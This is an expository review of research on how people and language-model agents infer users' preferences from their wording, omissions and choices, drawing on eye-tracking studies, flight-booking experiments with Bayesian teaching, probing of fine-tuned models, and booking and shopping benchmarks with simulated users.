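Speakers could include unneeded words out of habit, without reasoning about the listener. Dale and Reiter (1994), in *Computational Interpretations of the Gricean Maxims in the Generation of Referring Expressions*, suggest that speakers may reuse "reference scripts", sets of attributes that have worked before, without checking whether each is needed. They also cite eye-tracking experiments in which people began to speak before they had looked at all the objects. Someone describing a white bird who has seen only a black cup besides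 it may start with "the white", then notice a white cup and finish with "bird", although "the bird" would have been enough.

Their own method for generating descriptions works in a similar way. It goes through the attributes in a fixed order, includes each one that rules out at least one remaining alternative, and stops when only the target is left. For example, suppose a JetBlue flight with one stop is added to the three flights from the opening example. If airline comes first in the order, "JetBlue" rules out Delta and American, and "nonstop" then rules out the other JetBlue flight. The method produces "the nonstop JetBlue flight", although "the nonstop flight" would be enough. It doesn't take preferences into account, but its output looks like a request from someone who likes JetBlue.

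Dale and Reiter wanted computers to avoid misleading people by mentioning unneeded attributes. If a room has only one table and someone says "Sit by the brown wooden table", the hearer may wonder why the color and material matter. Someone who says "Sit by the newly painted table" wants the hearer to notice the extra detail and avoid touching the paint. When a user mentions an unneeded attribute, a booking agent has to decide whether the user meant to convey something by it.

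### When listeners stop looking for a reason

People make a related inference within a fraction of a second. When they hear "Pick up the tall cup", they tend to look at a tall cup sooner if a short cup is also in view, because the contrast gives the speaker a reason to say "tall". Psychologists call this *contrastive inference*.

When a speaker uses an adjective, listeners often infer that it distinguishes the object from another of the same kind, but this inference is weaker for adjectives that people use anyway. In an earlier study by Sedivy, a green banana nearby helped listeners find "the yellow banana", but a green cup did not help them find "the yellow cup". People rarely call a banana yellow without a reason, whereas they often mention the color of a cup. Kreiss and Degen, in *Production expectations modulate contrastive inference*, tie the size of the inference to how likely listeners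 think a speaker is to use the adjective for each object in view.

Grodner and Sedivy (2011), in *The Effect Of Speaker-Specific Information On Pragmatic Inferences*, tested whether the inference also depends on who is speaking. They tracked the eyes of 31 people who followed recorded instructions to move objects, and told about half of these participants that the speaker had an impairment that caused language and social problems. That speaker also mislabeled five objects, named three impossible locations, and used a modifier in 197 of the 234 descriptions where a plain noun would have been enough.

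Listeners who heard the ordinary speaker found the tall cup faster when a short one was present. Those who heard the unreliable speaker were no faster with the short cup present, although they responded to the literal meaning of "tall" just as quickly. With so few participants, the statistical results were unsurprisingly mixed. For words like "tall", the difference between the speakers was significant across listeners but not across sets of objects.

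In *Online pragmatic interpretations of scalar adjectives are affected by perceived speaker reliability*, Gardner, Dix and colleagues (2021) repeated the test with 48 students and again found the contrast effect only for the reliable speaker. They then played the unreliable speaker's instructions to 24 more students without mentioning any impairment, and the effect was again absent. A later analysis found no effect even at the start of the session, after at most ten redundant instructions. *Beliefs About the Speaker's Reasoning Ability Influence Pragmatic Interpretation* reports that Ryskin, Kurumada and Brown-Schmidt (2019) found the same result when listeners had enough exposure to the speaker.

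In *A model of rational interlocutors*, Wu and Cai (2026) review research on how people adjust to a conversational partner. They conclude that listeners withhold the inference when they don't believe the speaker chose the modifier for a reason. They add that the speaker's behavior alone can produce this belief.

It is less clear that redundancy alone can lead listeners to discount a speaker's extra words. Gardner and colleagues' speaker also gave too little information in some instructions and used the wrong noun in others. In a follow-up by Grodner and Sedivy, the speaker overused modifiers but made no other errors and was not described as impaired, and listeners still seemed to benefit from the contrast. Listeners may need a more obvious sign that something is wrong. When Grodner and Sedivy asked participants afterwards what they had found unusual, they often mentioned the wrong labels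 and rarely the extra adjectives.

These experiments measured where people looked while they worked out which object a speaker meant. Participants didn't have to infer what the speaker liked, so neither the rates nor the timing can be applied to a booking agent. The dependence on the speaker's usual behavior plausibly does carry over. An agent with a record of past requests could estimate how often a user names an attribute unnecessarily. If she says "the JetBlue flight" one week and "the Delta flight" the next, naming airlines looks like a habit. If she names the airline only when it is JetBlue, her words are better evidence of a preference.

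### Treating silence as irrelevance

An agent also has to interpret the attributes a user leaves out. Peng and colleagues give the most explicit rule for this. They treat an attribute as irrelevant to a comparison if the person doesn't name it when asked what mattered. Their full method also asks the person which option they prefer on each attribute.

The method swaps the two options' values on every combination of unmentioned attributes and keeps the person's original choice as the label each time, so the training data grow quickly. With $k$ unmentioned attributes, it creates up to $2^k-1$ new pairs. Flights in this task have eight attributes, so when a person mentions only price, one answer yields up to 128 comparisons, including the original.

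What these extra pairs teach the model goes beyond what the person's choice implies. Let $m$ be the advantage of her preferred option on the attributes she mentioned and $x$ its advantage on the others. Training on the original pair and on the pair with all the unmentioned values exchanged minimizes

$$-\log\sigma(m+x)-\log\sigma(m-x), \qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

A person would make both choices whenever $m$ is larger than the size of $x$, but for any fixed $m$, the sum is smallest when $x$ is zero. Suppose a user would pay up to 200 dollars more to fly JetBlue than Delta. She picks a JetBlue flight at 400 dollars over a Delta flight at 250, mentioning only the airline. She would also pick JetBlue if the fares were exchanged, so the pair with exchanged fares is also correct. Yet the training pushes the weight on price toward zero, even though she would choose the cheaper of two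 JetBlue flights to save 150 dollars. Only comparisons in which price decided the choice would push the weight back.

Peng and colleagues first tested the method on mushrooms with six attributes, such as color, smell and weight. A simulated person, whose preferences depended on one, three or all six attributes, answered every question correctly. The full method learned accurate preferences from fewer comparisons than training on choices alone, and its advantage was largest when only one attribute mattered. Leaving out either the attribute-by-attribute questions or the exchanged pairs made it somewhat worse.

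The simulated person in this test always listed every attribute that mattered, so any attribute she left out was irrelevant. The test could not show what happens when someone leaves out an attribute she cares about.

The flight task, which used descriptions that customers had typed, was harder in that respect. On average, only one in five of a customer's weights was zero, so 6.4 of the eight attributes mattered at least a little. A customer who mentioned three attributes would typically have left out at least three others that mattered to her. The rule probably helped anyway because customers tended to mention what mattered most to them, and treating the rest as zero is a reasonable first guess when there are few comparisons to learn from.

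Peng and colleagues also recruited 36 people to answer questions about mushrooms, 12 for each of three question formats. The answers produced the same pattern as the simulation. People who described what mattered in words did not report significantly more frustration or difficulty, or take significantly longer, than people who only compared mushrooms. With 12 people per group, the study could have missed a moderate difference. As in the flight game, the researchers gave participants the preferences to work from.

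### Other reasons for silence

Some preferences go unstated because they are obvious. In Degen and colleagues' second experiment, 61 pairs of people identified foods in usual and unusual colors. Speakers sometimes typed just "banana" for a yellow banana even when another banana was in view, presumably expecting the listener to assume the usual color. They always gave the color when it was needed to identify a blue banana.

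Most travelers prefer low fares and may see no need to say so, just as speakers tend not to mention that a banana is yellow. Someone who wanted an expensive ticket would have to say so. If so, a user's silence about price is evidence that they have the usual preference, and an agent should move its estimate toward what most travelers want. Peng and colleagues' rule would instead move the estimate toward zero. The difference matters most for preferences that nearly everyone shares.

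A user may also fail to mention an attribute because she hasn't noticed it. If she spots the JetBlue logo and types her request before reading the column of stops, her request doesn't reveal whether she cares about stops. Listeners consider such explanations. Wu and Cai describe an experiment by Fairchild and colleagues in which a speaker looks in a refrigerator and says "there are bananas and apples" without mentioning the pears. Participants attributed the omission to inability rather than unwillingness about twice as often for a non-native speaker as for a native one.

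Peng and colleagues ask users directly which attributes mattered. This does not help with attributes a user never saw, and users may still leave out attributes that seem too obvious to list.

Other preferences take too long to put into words. Someone booking a flight can easily type "nonstop", but few people would type "I'd accept a stop if it saved me more than 80 dollars, unless I had a meeting that morning".

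## Controlled tests of language models

Travelers may not state preferences that take too long to type, but those preferences can still affect which flights they choose. Qiu and colleagues tested whether language models could learn preferences from such choices alone. They adapted Lin and colleagues' flight game, replacing the customers with 624 simulated users and having each model play the booking assistant.

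The flights differed in departure time, duration, number of stops and price. A simulated user's weight on each attribute took one of five values between −1 and 1, and the 624 users cover every combination except complete indifference. In each of five rounds, the model recommended one of three flights, and the user then told it which flight scored highest under the user's weights. After every round, the researchers measured the model's held-out accuracy by having it choose from 100 new lists without feedback.

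The user always stated her choice in the form "I prefer Flight 2." The number only marks the flight's position on the list, so any user who wanted that flight would have said the same thing. The task therefore tests whether a model can infer preferences from what the user chooses, but not from how she words the choice. A model could do well on it and still treat "the JetBlue flight" and "the nonstop flight" as the same request when both refer to the same flight.

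### Off-the-shelf models

Qiu and colleagues used a Bayesian assistant, a program that calculates the inference exactly, as a standard. It starts by treating all 624 users as equally likely. After each choice, it rules out every user who would have chosen differently and recommends the flight that scores highest under the average weights of those who remain. Even this assistant can't identify every user from five choices.

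| Assistant | Released | Accuracy after one round | Accuracy after five rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 2024 | 37% | 40% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2024 | 36% | 38% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2024 | 45% | 58% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 2024 | 37% | 37% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 2024 | 42% | 49% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 2024 | 45% | 51% |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 2025 | 40% | 42% |
| People | – | 39% | 47% |
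| Bayesian assistant | – | 58% | 81% |

Random guessing would score 33 percent. Five of the eight models gained three points or less from four more rounds of feedback. Llama 3.3 70B gained the most, and its final score matched the Bayesian assistant's score after a single choice. The human scores come from 720 people who played the assistant for 48 of the simulated users. When they had little evidence, these participants tended to use simple rules such as picking the cheapest flight. *Teaching LLMs to reason like Bayesians* (van Steenkiste and Linzen, 2026) describes the same habit in language models with no special training for the task.

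Qiu and colleagues tried several ways to improve Gemma 2 9B's accuracy. It stayed below 40 percent when they prompted the model to reason step by step, gave it the flight details as plain numbers or extended the game to 30 rounds. Telling the model what the Bayesian assistant had inferred about the user raised its accuracy only from 37 to 38 percent, so part of its difficulty was in turning known preferences into a choice.

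The models inferred more about the user's preferences than they used in their recommendations. When the researchers asked Gemma to rate the user's preferences on a scale of 1 to 5, then used a formula to pick flights from its ratings, accuracy rose to 48 percent. The same procedure raised accuracy from 42 to 50 percent for GPT-4.1 Mini and from 51 to 57 percent for Gemini 1.5 Pro.

These models are old by current standards, and there appear to be no published results on the flight task for models released in 2026. The newest models tested on any version of the task seem to be GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave them a record of five choices and let them question the user before predicting the sixth, so its results aren't comparable with those in the table. Qiu and colleagues also leave open whether models trained to reason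 at length before answering would do better. The table is good evidence that models from 2024 and early 2025 made poor use of a user's choices, but a current model could score much higher.

### Learning from educated guesses

Qiu and colleagues then fine-tuned three of the smaller models, training them further on 6,240 complete games, ten for each simulated user. In one version, the assistant in these games always recommended the right flight, as if it already knew the user's preferences. In the other, it recommended whatever the Bayesian assistant would have recommended, which was often wrong in the early rounds. They call the second method *Bayesian teaching*.

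The table gives accuracy after five rounds, on flights and on two tasks that were not part of the training:

| Task | Model | Before training | Trained on correct answers | Bayesian teaching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flights | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 61% | 76% |
| Flights | Llama 3.1 8B | 38% | 62% | 75% |
| Flights | Qwen 2.5 7B | 37% | 53% | 68% |
| Hotels | Gemma 2 9B | 37% | 53% | 66% |
| Hotels | Llama 3.1 8B | 41% | 56% | 65% |
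| Hotels | Qwen 2.5 7B | 36% | 48% | 59% |
| Web shopping | Gemma 2 9B | 54% | 61% | 73% |
| Web shopping | Llama 3.1 8B | 59% | 63% | 70% |
| Web shopping | Qwen 2.5 7B | 43% | 66% | 69% |

Imitating an assistant that makes mistakes works better than imitating one that never does, because the correct answer often depends on something the model can't see. Suppose that 70 percent of the users whose preferences fit the choices so far would want the JetBlue flight and 30 percent would want the Delta flight. In the correct-answer examples, the assistant recommends JetBlue in about 70 of every 100 such games and Delta in the other 30, although nothing in the record distinguishes the two groups. In the Bayesian examples, it recommends JetBlue every time.

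With unlimited data, a model trained on correct answers would also learn that JetBlue is the better guess. With few examples of any particular history, it must find that pattern among labels that look partly random. Limited data is probably not the whole explanation, because Qiu and colleagues report no significant improvement when they fine-tuned on more examples.

They also tested two less interesting explanations on Gemma. One was that occasional wrong answers help by stopping a model from memorizing its training data. But when they replaced 40 percent of the correct answers with random wrong ones, about as many errors as the Bayesian assistant makes, accuracy after five rounds was only 45 percent. The Bayesian assistant's errors must therefore help because they are reasonable guesses.

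The other explanation was that the trained model learned a correct prior from the Bayesian assistant, which started by treating all users as equally likely, as they in fact were. When the assistant started from Gemma's prior about travelers instead, the trained model's accuracy fell from 76 to 71 percent, and when it started from the opposite prior, accuracy fell to 66 percent. Both results are still better than the 61 percent from training on correct answers, so the prior accounts for only part of the benefit.

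When trained on preferences instead of recommendations, Gemma reported the user's preferences well enough for a formula to pick the right flight 79 percent of the time, but its own recommendations were right only 55 percent of the time. Training on both raised the accuracy of its recommendations to 78 percent, close to the Bayesian assistant's 81 percent.

### How far the skill transfers

The flight results alone can't show that the models learned a general skill, because the same 624 users appeared in training and testing, though with different flights. The hotel and shopping tasks are better evidence. Hotels, like flights, had four attributes, such as distance to downtown and rating. The shopping task used real product descriptions, and the simulated shoppers wanted things like a machine-washable shirt in size XL. A Bayesian assistant would be hard to write for this task, because shoppers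 may care about almost anything in a description. Models trained directly on shopping games reached 81 to 84 percent, so training on flights provided a good part of the possible gain.

van Steenkiste and Linzen conclude that language models can internalize the core principles of Bayesian inference. A later experiment suggests a narrower lesson. Li, Chang and Garcia (2026), in *Learning What to Ask and What to Believe*, trained Llama 3.1 8B to imitate a Bayesian program on three tasks: recommending films, working out hidden logic circuits and guessing words. In the film task, the model asked a simulated user to compare ten pairs of films, then recommended one of 40 others. Before training, its recommendation ranked about halfway down the user's own ordering on average. Afterwards, it ranked about a tenth of the way down.

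When Li and colleagues left one task out of training, however, little of the skill carried over to it. The two results are compatible because Qiu and colleagues' tasks, such as booking flights and hotels, are much more alike than Li and colleagues' tasks, such as recommending films and decoding circuits. In all of Qiu and colleagues' tasks, the model chooses from a list, learns what the user wanted and chooses again. The model may have carried over a good routine for that kind of exchange. Such a routine would help a booking agent, but it might not help the agent interpret a remark about legroom.

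Li and colleagues also found that models did better when they wrote down their current estimate of the user's weights before each question, and each film's score before recommending one. Models trained only on the questions and recommendations gathered much of the necessary information but often failed to use it.

### People as users

The simulated users never made mistakes, and as many of them liked expensive flights as cheap ones. To test more realistic users, Qiu and colleagues recruited 500 people, who rated their preferences for each attribute and then chose one flight from each of five lists of three. The researchers asked them to choose in line with their ratings, but only 60 percent of their choices matched the flight that their ratings predicted.

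Some of these mismatches may come from the rating scale. Someone who gives the strongest rating to both low price and short duration can't say how many dollars an hour is worth to them, and someone who only wants to avoid flying at night can't express that as a preference for earlier or later departures. The 60 percent figure therefore combines careless choices with preferences that the scale could not capture. In either case, an agent that relied on these ratings would often have booked a flight the person didn't choose.

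The Bayesian assistant and the models with Bayesian teaching did worse with people than with simulated users. The original models did better with people, because most people had predictable preferences such as low fares. The original Gemma was right about 60 percent of the time with people and 37 percent of the time with simulated users. Unlike the original models, the models with Bayesian teaching improved as they saw more choices. They consistently beat the models trained on correct answers, but they beat the original models only in some model families. For many users, then, a sensible guess based on what travelers usually prefer was nearly as good as what a small model could learn from a few choices.

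The models with Bayesian teaching also outperformed the Bayesian assistant, which Qiu and colleagues see as a sign that language models handle inconsistent behavior better. But the comparison puts the assistant at a disadvantage, because the assistant assumes that users never err. A single choice that conflicts with a user's true weights rules them out for the rest of the game. A fairer comparison would use an assistant with the noisily rational choice rule and a finite $\beta$, so that such a choice would only make those weights less likely.

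*Agentic-Priors* (Arcanjo, Li and Stein, 2026) offers a better test of what language models know about people in general. It used seven sets of real people's choices, including train journeys in Switzerland, trips around London, new cars and credit cards. It asked a language model how a typical person, or one with a given age and income, would trade one attribute against another. For example, how many francs would a train traveler in Switzerland pay to save an hour? If the answer is 30, an extra minute of travel counts the same as half a franc on the fare. A separate program turned these answers into a prior over the attribute weights and updated it by Bayes' rule after each choice.

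Before the program had seen any choices, this prior raised accuracy by between 5 and 40 percentage points over a prior that assumed nothing. Showing the language model a person's past choices and having it predict the next one directly was never significantly better than the combination and was up to 18 points worse. The language model was good at guessing what people want, but the plausible ranges it gave for its answers were far too narrow. Arcanjo and colleagues had to widen them about 16-fold so that the program could still learn from people's choices.

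Such a prior soon loses its advantage as data accumulate. It was about as useful as a survey of 6 to 40 other users, depending on the dataset, as measured by the probabilities it gave to people's actual choices. A description of the person added little on most datasets. An agent could therefore start from a language model's picture of the typical traveler and learn from the user's own choices how she differs.

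### Beliefs inside the trained models

A model could match the Bayesian assistant's recommendations without representing anything like a belief about the user's preferences. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues looked inside the models that Qiu and colleagues had trained. They focused on the versions of Gemma 2 9B and found the same overall pattern in Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B.

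One measure was Bayes accuracy, which is how often a model recommends the same flight as the Bayesian assistant, whether or not the user wanted it. The model with Bayesian teaching scored 0.84, the one trained on correct answers scored 0.69, and the original model scored close to chance. Shuffling the order of the earlier rounds made no significant difference to either trained model, as Bayes' rule requires. When the model with Bayesian teaching disagreed with the assistant, it usually favored the assistant's second choice, giving that flight an average probability of 52 percent, compared with 17 percent for the worst flight.

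The researchers used linear probes to test whether the models contained information about preferences. A linear probe is a simple formula that researchers fit to the numbers inside a network to see whether it can recover some quantity, in this case the assistant's probability for each possible weight on each attribute. In both trained models, the probes began to work in the middle layers, and they worked better in the model with Bayesian teaching. They recovered almost nothing from the original model.

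| Measure | Bayesian teaching | Trained on correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes accuracy | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Distance between decoded beliefs and the assistant's after four rounds (lower is better) | 0.25 | 0.40 |
| Accuracy after researchers insert a belief | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| Accuracy after researchers insert the other model's belief | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Bayes accuracy when a formula chooses from decoded beliefs | 0.86 | 0.78 |

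A successful probe shows that the information is present, but the model may never use it. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues therefore inserted a belief, such as a strong preference for cheap flights, and checked whether the model's recommendation changed when it should and otherwise stayed the same. To do this, they averaged the network's internal numbers over 500 games in which that belief was strong, then blended the average into a new game. The model with Bayesian teaching responded correctly 77 percent of the time, counting the two kinds of case equally. Blending in random numbers of the same overall size hardly changed its recommendations, so the disturbance alone wasn't responsible for the changes.

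The model trained on correct answers scored 0.52, close to chance. Its recommendations depended much less on the beliefs that the probes had found. In the other model, changing a single layer at a single word did nothing. The researchers had to alter eight layers across more than 30 tokens to produce an effect, which suggests that this information is spread widely through the network.

They then exchanged beliefs between the two models. The model trained on correct answers improved its accuracy from 0.52 to 0.61 when given beliefs from the model with Bayesian teaching. The reverse exchange lowered the Bayesian-taught model's accuracy from 0.77 to 0.61. Better beliefs therefore helped, but the model trained on correct answers still couldn't use them as well as the model they came from.

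The last row of the table separates the two problems another way. The researchers used the expected-value formula to calculate the best flight from each model's decoded beliefs. This raised Bayes accuracy by only 0.02 for the model with Bayesian teaching but by 0.09 for the other model, which narrowed the gap between them from 0.15 to 0.08. About half of the gap therefore came from the beliefs themselves and about half from how well the models used them. The split is approximate because the researchers fit the probes to the assistant's beliefs, and a probe may extract more or less than the network can use.

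A booking agent can recommend the wrong flight for two reasons. If it has inferred the wrong preference, it needs better evidence or training. If it has inferred the right preference but still recommends the wrong flight, a formula that scores flights from its stated beliefs may be enough to fix the error. Qiu and colleagues' results with the 1-to-5 ratings are consistent with this.

In *BayesBench*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in models that had no Bayesian teaching. They showed seven Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 models, most of them from 2024, a series of film ratings from one of four types of user. The prompts described each type by its average rating for each film. Larger models were better at identifying the type but didn't reliably predict how the user would rate a new film. Asking the models to assume the type they had identified could improve their predictions,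 but these still fell short.

### Filling gaps in an instruction

In the flight task, the user always identifies one flight. Real instructions often leave out details, and an agent then has to decide whether to infer them or ask. Dong and colleagues treat this as a calculation. A question is worth asking if the agent's choice will be enough better with the answer than without it:

$$\sum_y P(y \mid q)\,\max_x EU(x \mid y) \;-\; \max_x EU(x) \;>\; c$$

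Here $y$ is a possible answer to question $q$, and $c$ is the value lost by bothering the user. In the earlier example, booking the JetBlue flight immediately had an expected value of 0.70. If a question would remove the uncertainty, booking afterwards would have a value of 1, so the question is worth asking whenever $c$ is below 0.30.

An agent can apply this rule only if it knows how reliable its inferences about a particular user are. *When Contextual Inference Fails* (Bila, Naszádi and colleagues, 2026) tested this in a game called Build What I Mean, in which a model built structures from colored blocks by following typed instructions. Some instructions left out a color or a number. For example, after telling the builder to stack three blue blocks, a speaker might ask for two more blocks beside them without giving a color. The natural inference is that these should also be blue.

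The model worked with two speakers, called Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gave 20 instructions and left out a detail in 12 of them. The natural inference about the missing detail was always right for Pia but wrong in 8 of the 12 cases for Lisa, although everything she said was true. After each attempt, the model saw the structure the speaker had wanted, so it could learn how far to rely on that inference with each speaker. Lisa said too little, whereas the unreliable speaker in the eye-tracking studies had mostly said too much.

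In one version, the model rated its confidence from 1 to 4 after each attempt. In the other, it could ask a question first. A correct structure earned 10 points, a wrong one lost 10 and each question cost 5. All three models date from 2025:

| Measure | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaps filled from context with Pia | 98% | 88.8% | 92.4% |
| Gaps filled from context with Lisa | 79% | 70% | 92.4% |
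| Drop in confidence with Lisa (points) | 0.6 | 0.28 | 0.1 |
| Questions to Pia | 0.25 | 11.75 | 8.5 |
| Questions to Lisa | 0 | 12 | 9.5 |
| Correct structures when questions were allowed | 73.1% | 85.6% | 89.4% |
| Approximate total score | 184 | 166 | 225 |

All three models could make the natural inference without any examples. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro also became less confident about Lisa's incomplete instructions while remaining sure about her complete ones. This was correct, because only her omissions were unreliable.

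The models' questions hardly reflected the difference between the speakers. If a model has a probability $p$ of guessing a missing detail correctly, guessing earns $20p - 10$ points on average, while asking earns 5 if the model then builds correctly. It should therefore ask whenever $p$ is below 0.75. Once it has learned how the speakers differ, it should ask Lisa about every missing detail and Pia about none. GPT-5.1 asked both speakers almost no questions, although its confidence had dropped the most. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked both about nearly every missing detail, and Claude Opus 4.5 asked Lisa only one more question than Pia.

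The scores in the last row are calculated from average accuracy and the number of questions. A builder that knew both speakers from the start would score 340, one that asked about every gap would score 280, and one that always made the natural inference and never asked would score 240. All three models scored below 240. Claude Opus 4.5 had the best accuracy but lost 90 points by asking questions, nearly half of them to a speaker whose omissions it could have filled in correctly. Gemini 2.5 Pro asked about almost every missing detail and still built one structure in seven incorrectly, so missing information can't explain most of its errors.

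Bila and colleagues don't establish why lower confidence failed to produce better questions, but the models' answers at the end of the confidence version offer a clue. When asked to compare the speakers, the models recognized that Pia was easier to follow, but they said this was because Lisa left out more information, when both had left out information equally often. If a model thinks the omissions themselves are the problem, it has no reason to treat Pia's omissions differently from Lisa's.

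Asking too often may also have slowed the models' learning, because a builder that always asks never tests its own guesses. It could still learn from the answers, since Pia's always match the context and most of Lisa's don't, but it would have to compare each answer with what it would have guessed. Excessive asking can't explain the behavior of GPT-5.1, which didn't ask even after many of its guesses failed. The confidence ratings and the questions came from separate experiments, so the data don't show that a model's confidence fell in the same sessions in which it failed to ask.

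People were more selective than the models about when to ask questions. In an earlier study with the same instructions, half of the 80 participants typed at least one question, although nobody answered. These 40 asked questions about 37.1 percent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 percent of Pia's. They lost no points for asking, so the study doesn't show that they would have scored better than the models.

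A booking agent needs the same ability when a user says "another one to Boston" and leaves out the airline. If she has always meant "the same as last time" when she left out a detail, the agent can book without asking. But Build What I Mean tests only how a model completes the current instruction. The missing details are the colors and numbers of blocks, and whether Pia likes blue doesn't affect the game. A model could fill in every detail correctly without inferring any preference that would apply to the next structure.

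### Varying the words and the options separately

The flight task varies the options and keeps the wording fixed, while other research concentrates on wording. In *PRAGREST*, Park, Huang and colleagues (2026) trained language models to compare what a speaker said with what she would probably have said if she had meant something else, which is the main comparison a pragmatic listener makes. The accuracy of Qwen3 14B (2025) rose from 81.7 to 85.8 percent on one test of implied meaning and from 82.7 to 86.5 percent on another. A version trained without the comparison reached 84.6 and 84.3 percent, so much of the gain came from practice with implied meaning in general. The tests don't involve lists of options or lasting preferences.

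No published experiment appears to vary the wording and the option set independently and measure what a language model infers about a user's preferences. Such an experiment could use the earlier worked example, in which the user asks for "the JetBlue flight" and the model must infer whether she likes JetBlue or likes expensive flights. Raising the fare of an added Delta flight from 380 to 420 dollars should increase the probability the model assigns to her liking JetBlue. With the original three flights, changing her words to "the expensive flight" should decrease that probability.

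How often speakers describe their preferences affects the size of each change but not its direction. A model that uses only the choice would respond to the change in fare but not the change in wording, and a model that uses only the words would do the reverse. The experimenter would then have the model book a flight from a new list without an instruction, because a model can report a preference correctly and still choose the wrong flight, as the results with Gemma show.

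## Booking and shopping benchmarks with simulated users

In Build What I Mean, a model had to decide when to ask about the color of a missing block. Agents in booking and shopping benchmarks face the same decision during a longer task. The agent receives a request, such as a trip to plan, and a catalogue of flights, hotels or products. A simulated user, usually a language model following written rules, has preferences that the agent can't see, and the benchmark scores the option the agent finally chooses.

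The final score doesn't show how the agent reached its choice. It may have inferred the preferences from what the user said, asked about them, found what it needed by searching, or chosen well by luck. *PriceBench* (2026) gives models 3,600 choices among real New York hotels to measure what determines their choice when a request leaves several hotels open. In these cases, the model's own preferences about price, quality or brand determine its choice. If they happen to match the user's preferences, the agent will look as if it had inferred them.

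### Asking about preferences

*UserBench* (Qian, Liu et al., 2025) tested 11 models as travel agents on 471 trips. GPT-4o plays a user who gives the basic facts of a trip but leaves out her preferences. Each trip involves two to four bookings, such as a flight and a hotel, and she has two to four preferences about each. A correct search returns 18 options per booking. Three satisfy every preference, ten violate at least one, and five are irrelevant or absurd, such as a flight that takes 1,000 hours. The cheapest suitable option scores 1, the other two score 0.8, and the rest score 0.

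When the agent asks a specific question about a preference, the simulated user reveals it indirectly. If she wants a direct flight, she may say that her schedule is tight and that she likes to spend little time in transit. If the agent goes three turns without asking a useful question, she volunteers a randomly chosen preference.

| Model | Score with one answer per booking | Preferences revealed | Score with several answers allowed | Preferences revealed |
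|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 | 27% | 0.71 | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.32 | 30% | 0.67 | 37% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.31 | 34% | 0.61 | 42% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.21 | 32% | 0.39 | 17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.20 | 23% | 0.37 | 32% |

An agent that ignored the absurd options and picked at random from the other 13 would score 0.20. Several models scored about the same when they could give only one answer. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so current ones may do better.

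When an agent can give several answers, its score is a poor measure of how well it understands the user. The benchmark scores only the best option listed and doesn't penalize the others, so an agent that listed every option would score 1. GPT-4o more than doubled its score while learning roughly half as many preferences.

UserBench mainly rewards asking about preferences. When models could give only one answer per booking, even the best at asking, Claude Sonnet 4, drew out only 26 percent of the preferences with its questions, and the simulated user volunteered another 8 percent. The rules make asking harder than it would be with a person. An agent that asks "Do you have any preferences for the car?" gets a stock reply that the question is too vague, and a good question brings out only one preference at a time. The largest trips involve 12 preferences, and the agent has 20 turns for all its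 questions, searches and answers. But Qian and colleagues found that allowing more turns did not consistently help, so the turn limit can't fully explain the low percentages.

The agent has to interpret the hints, but the benchmark doesn't measure this separately. It counts a preference as revealed once the user has hinted at it, whether or not the agent understood. Testing a version in which the user states the same preferences outright would show how much the indirect wording lowers scores. Claude Sonnet 4 received the most hints but didn't get the highest score, which could mean that it misinterpreted some of them or failed to use the information.

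### Inferring which item a shopper wants

The method in *Where and What* relies on inference instead. It works in a virtual shop with many scenes, each showing about 20 items. In one dialogue, the assistant suggests blue jeans. The shopper agrees that the size is right but asks what else there is, and later accepts grey pants. A system that looked only for items matching her stated size would not rule out the jeans.

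The method treats each utterance as an action that the shopper takes to get the item she wants. A language model first reduces the utterance to an intention, an attribute and a value, such as asking for an item in a certain color. A second model, which also sees the scene, then estimates how likely that action would be if the shopper wanted item $i$ and if she did not. Leaving out a term for changes in her preferences, the score for each item is

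$$r_i = \prod_{\tau=1}^{t} \frac{P(a_\tau \mid \text{wants } i,\ \text{scene},\ a_{<\tau})}{P(a_\tau \mid \text{does not want } i,\ \text{scene},\ a_{<\tau})}$$

where $a_\tau$ is her action at turn $\tau$ and $a_{<\tau}$ are her earlier ones. Suppose that 5 percent of shoppers who want the jeans would ask for other options after seeing them, compared with 30 percent of those who don't. Her question then divides the score of the jeans by six.

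The researchers tested the method on recorded dialogues from two datasets, SIMMC 2.1 and SCREEN. Its first choice was the shopper's target 38.8 percent of the time on SIMMC 2.1 and 39.4 percent on SCREEN. Removing the inverse inference lowered accuracy to 31.9 and 34.0 percent. Half of the test dialogues required a move to another scene, and removing the component that chooses the scene lowered accuracy about as much, to 33.7 and 30.3 percent. Asking questions could not affect the score, because the shopper's side of each dialogue was already fixed.

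This is the clearest evidence from a shopping benchmark that reasoning backward from utterances helps. It's a limited test of wording, though, because reducing a request to an intention, an attribute and a value records that a shopper mentioned color but loses the difference between "maybe something in grey" and "only grey". The SCREEN dialogues are also synthetic, so the method may partly be recovering patterns from the program that generated them.

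### Requirements that an agent can find by looking

Some unstated requirements come from the situation rather than the user's tastes. *Implicit Intelligence* (Sirdeshmukh and Wetter, 2026) tested 16 models on 205 tasks in a simulated iPhone. In one task, the user asks the agent to connect a colleague's AirPods so that they can listen to a podcast with one earbud each. The audio settings, which the agent can check, play different sound in each ear and have the balance far to the right. The agent should switch to mono and center the balance so that both listeners hear the same thing.

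The agent can't ask the user anything, so it has to search for such details and work out why they matter. The best model, GPT-5.2 Pro, met every requirement in 48.3 percent of the tasks. It met 72.7 percent of the requirements in an average task, so it often missed only part of what the user needed. In the 156 partly successful attempts the researchers examined, agents often acted without looking around first, or turned on a feature without adjusting the settings it depended on.

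Sirdeshmukh and Wetter revised tasks until a model failed them, and kept only those that at least one leading model failed and at least one passed. So the pass rate doesn't show how often agents fail at everyday requests.

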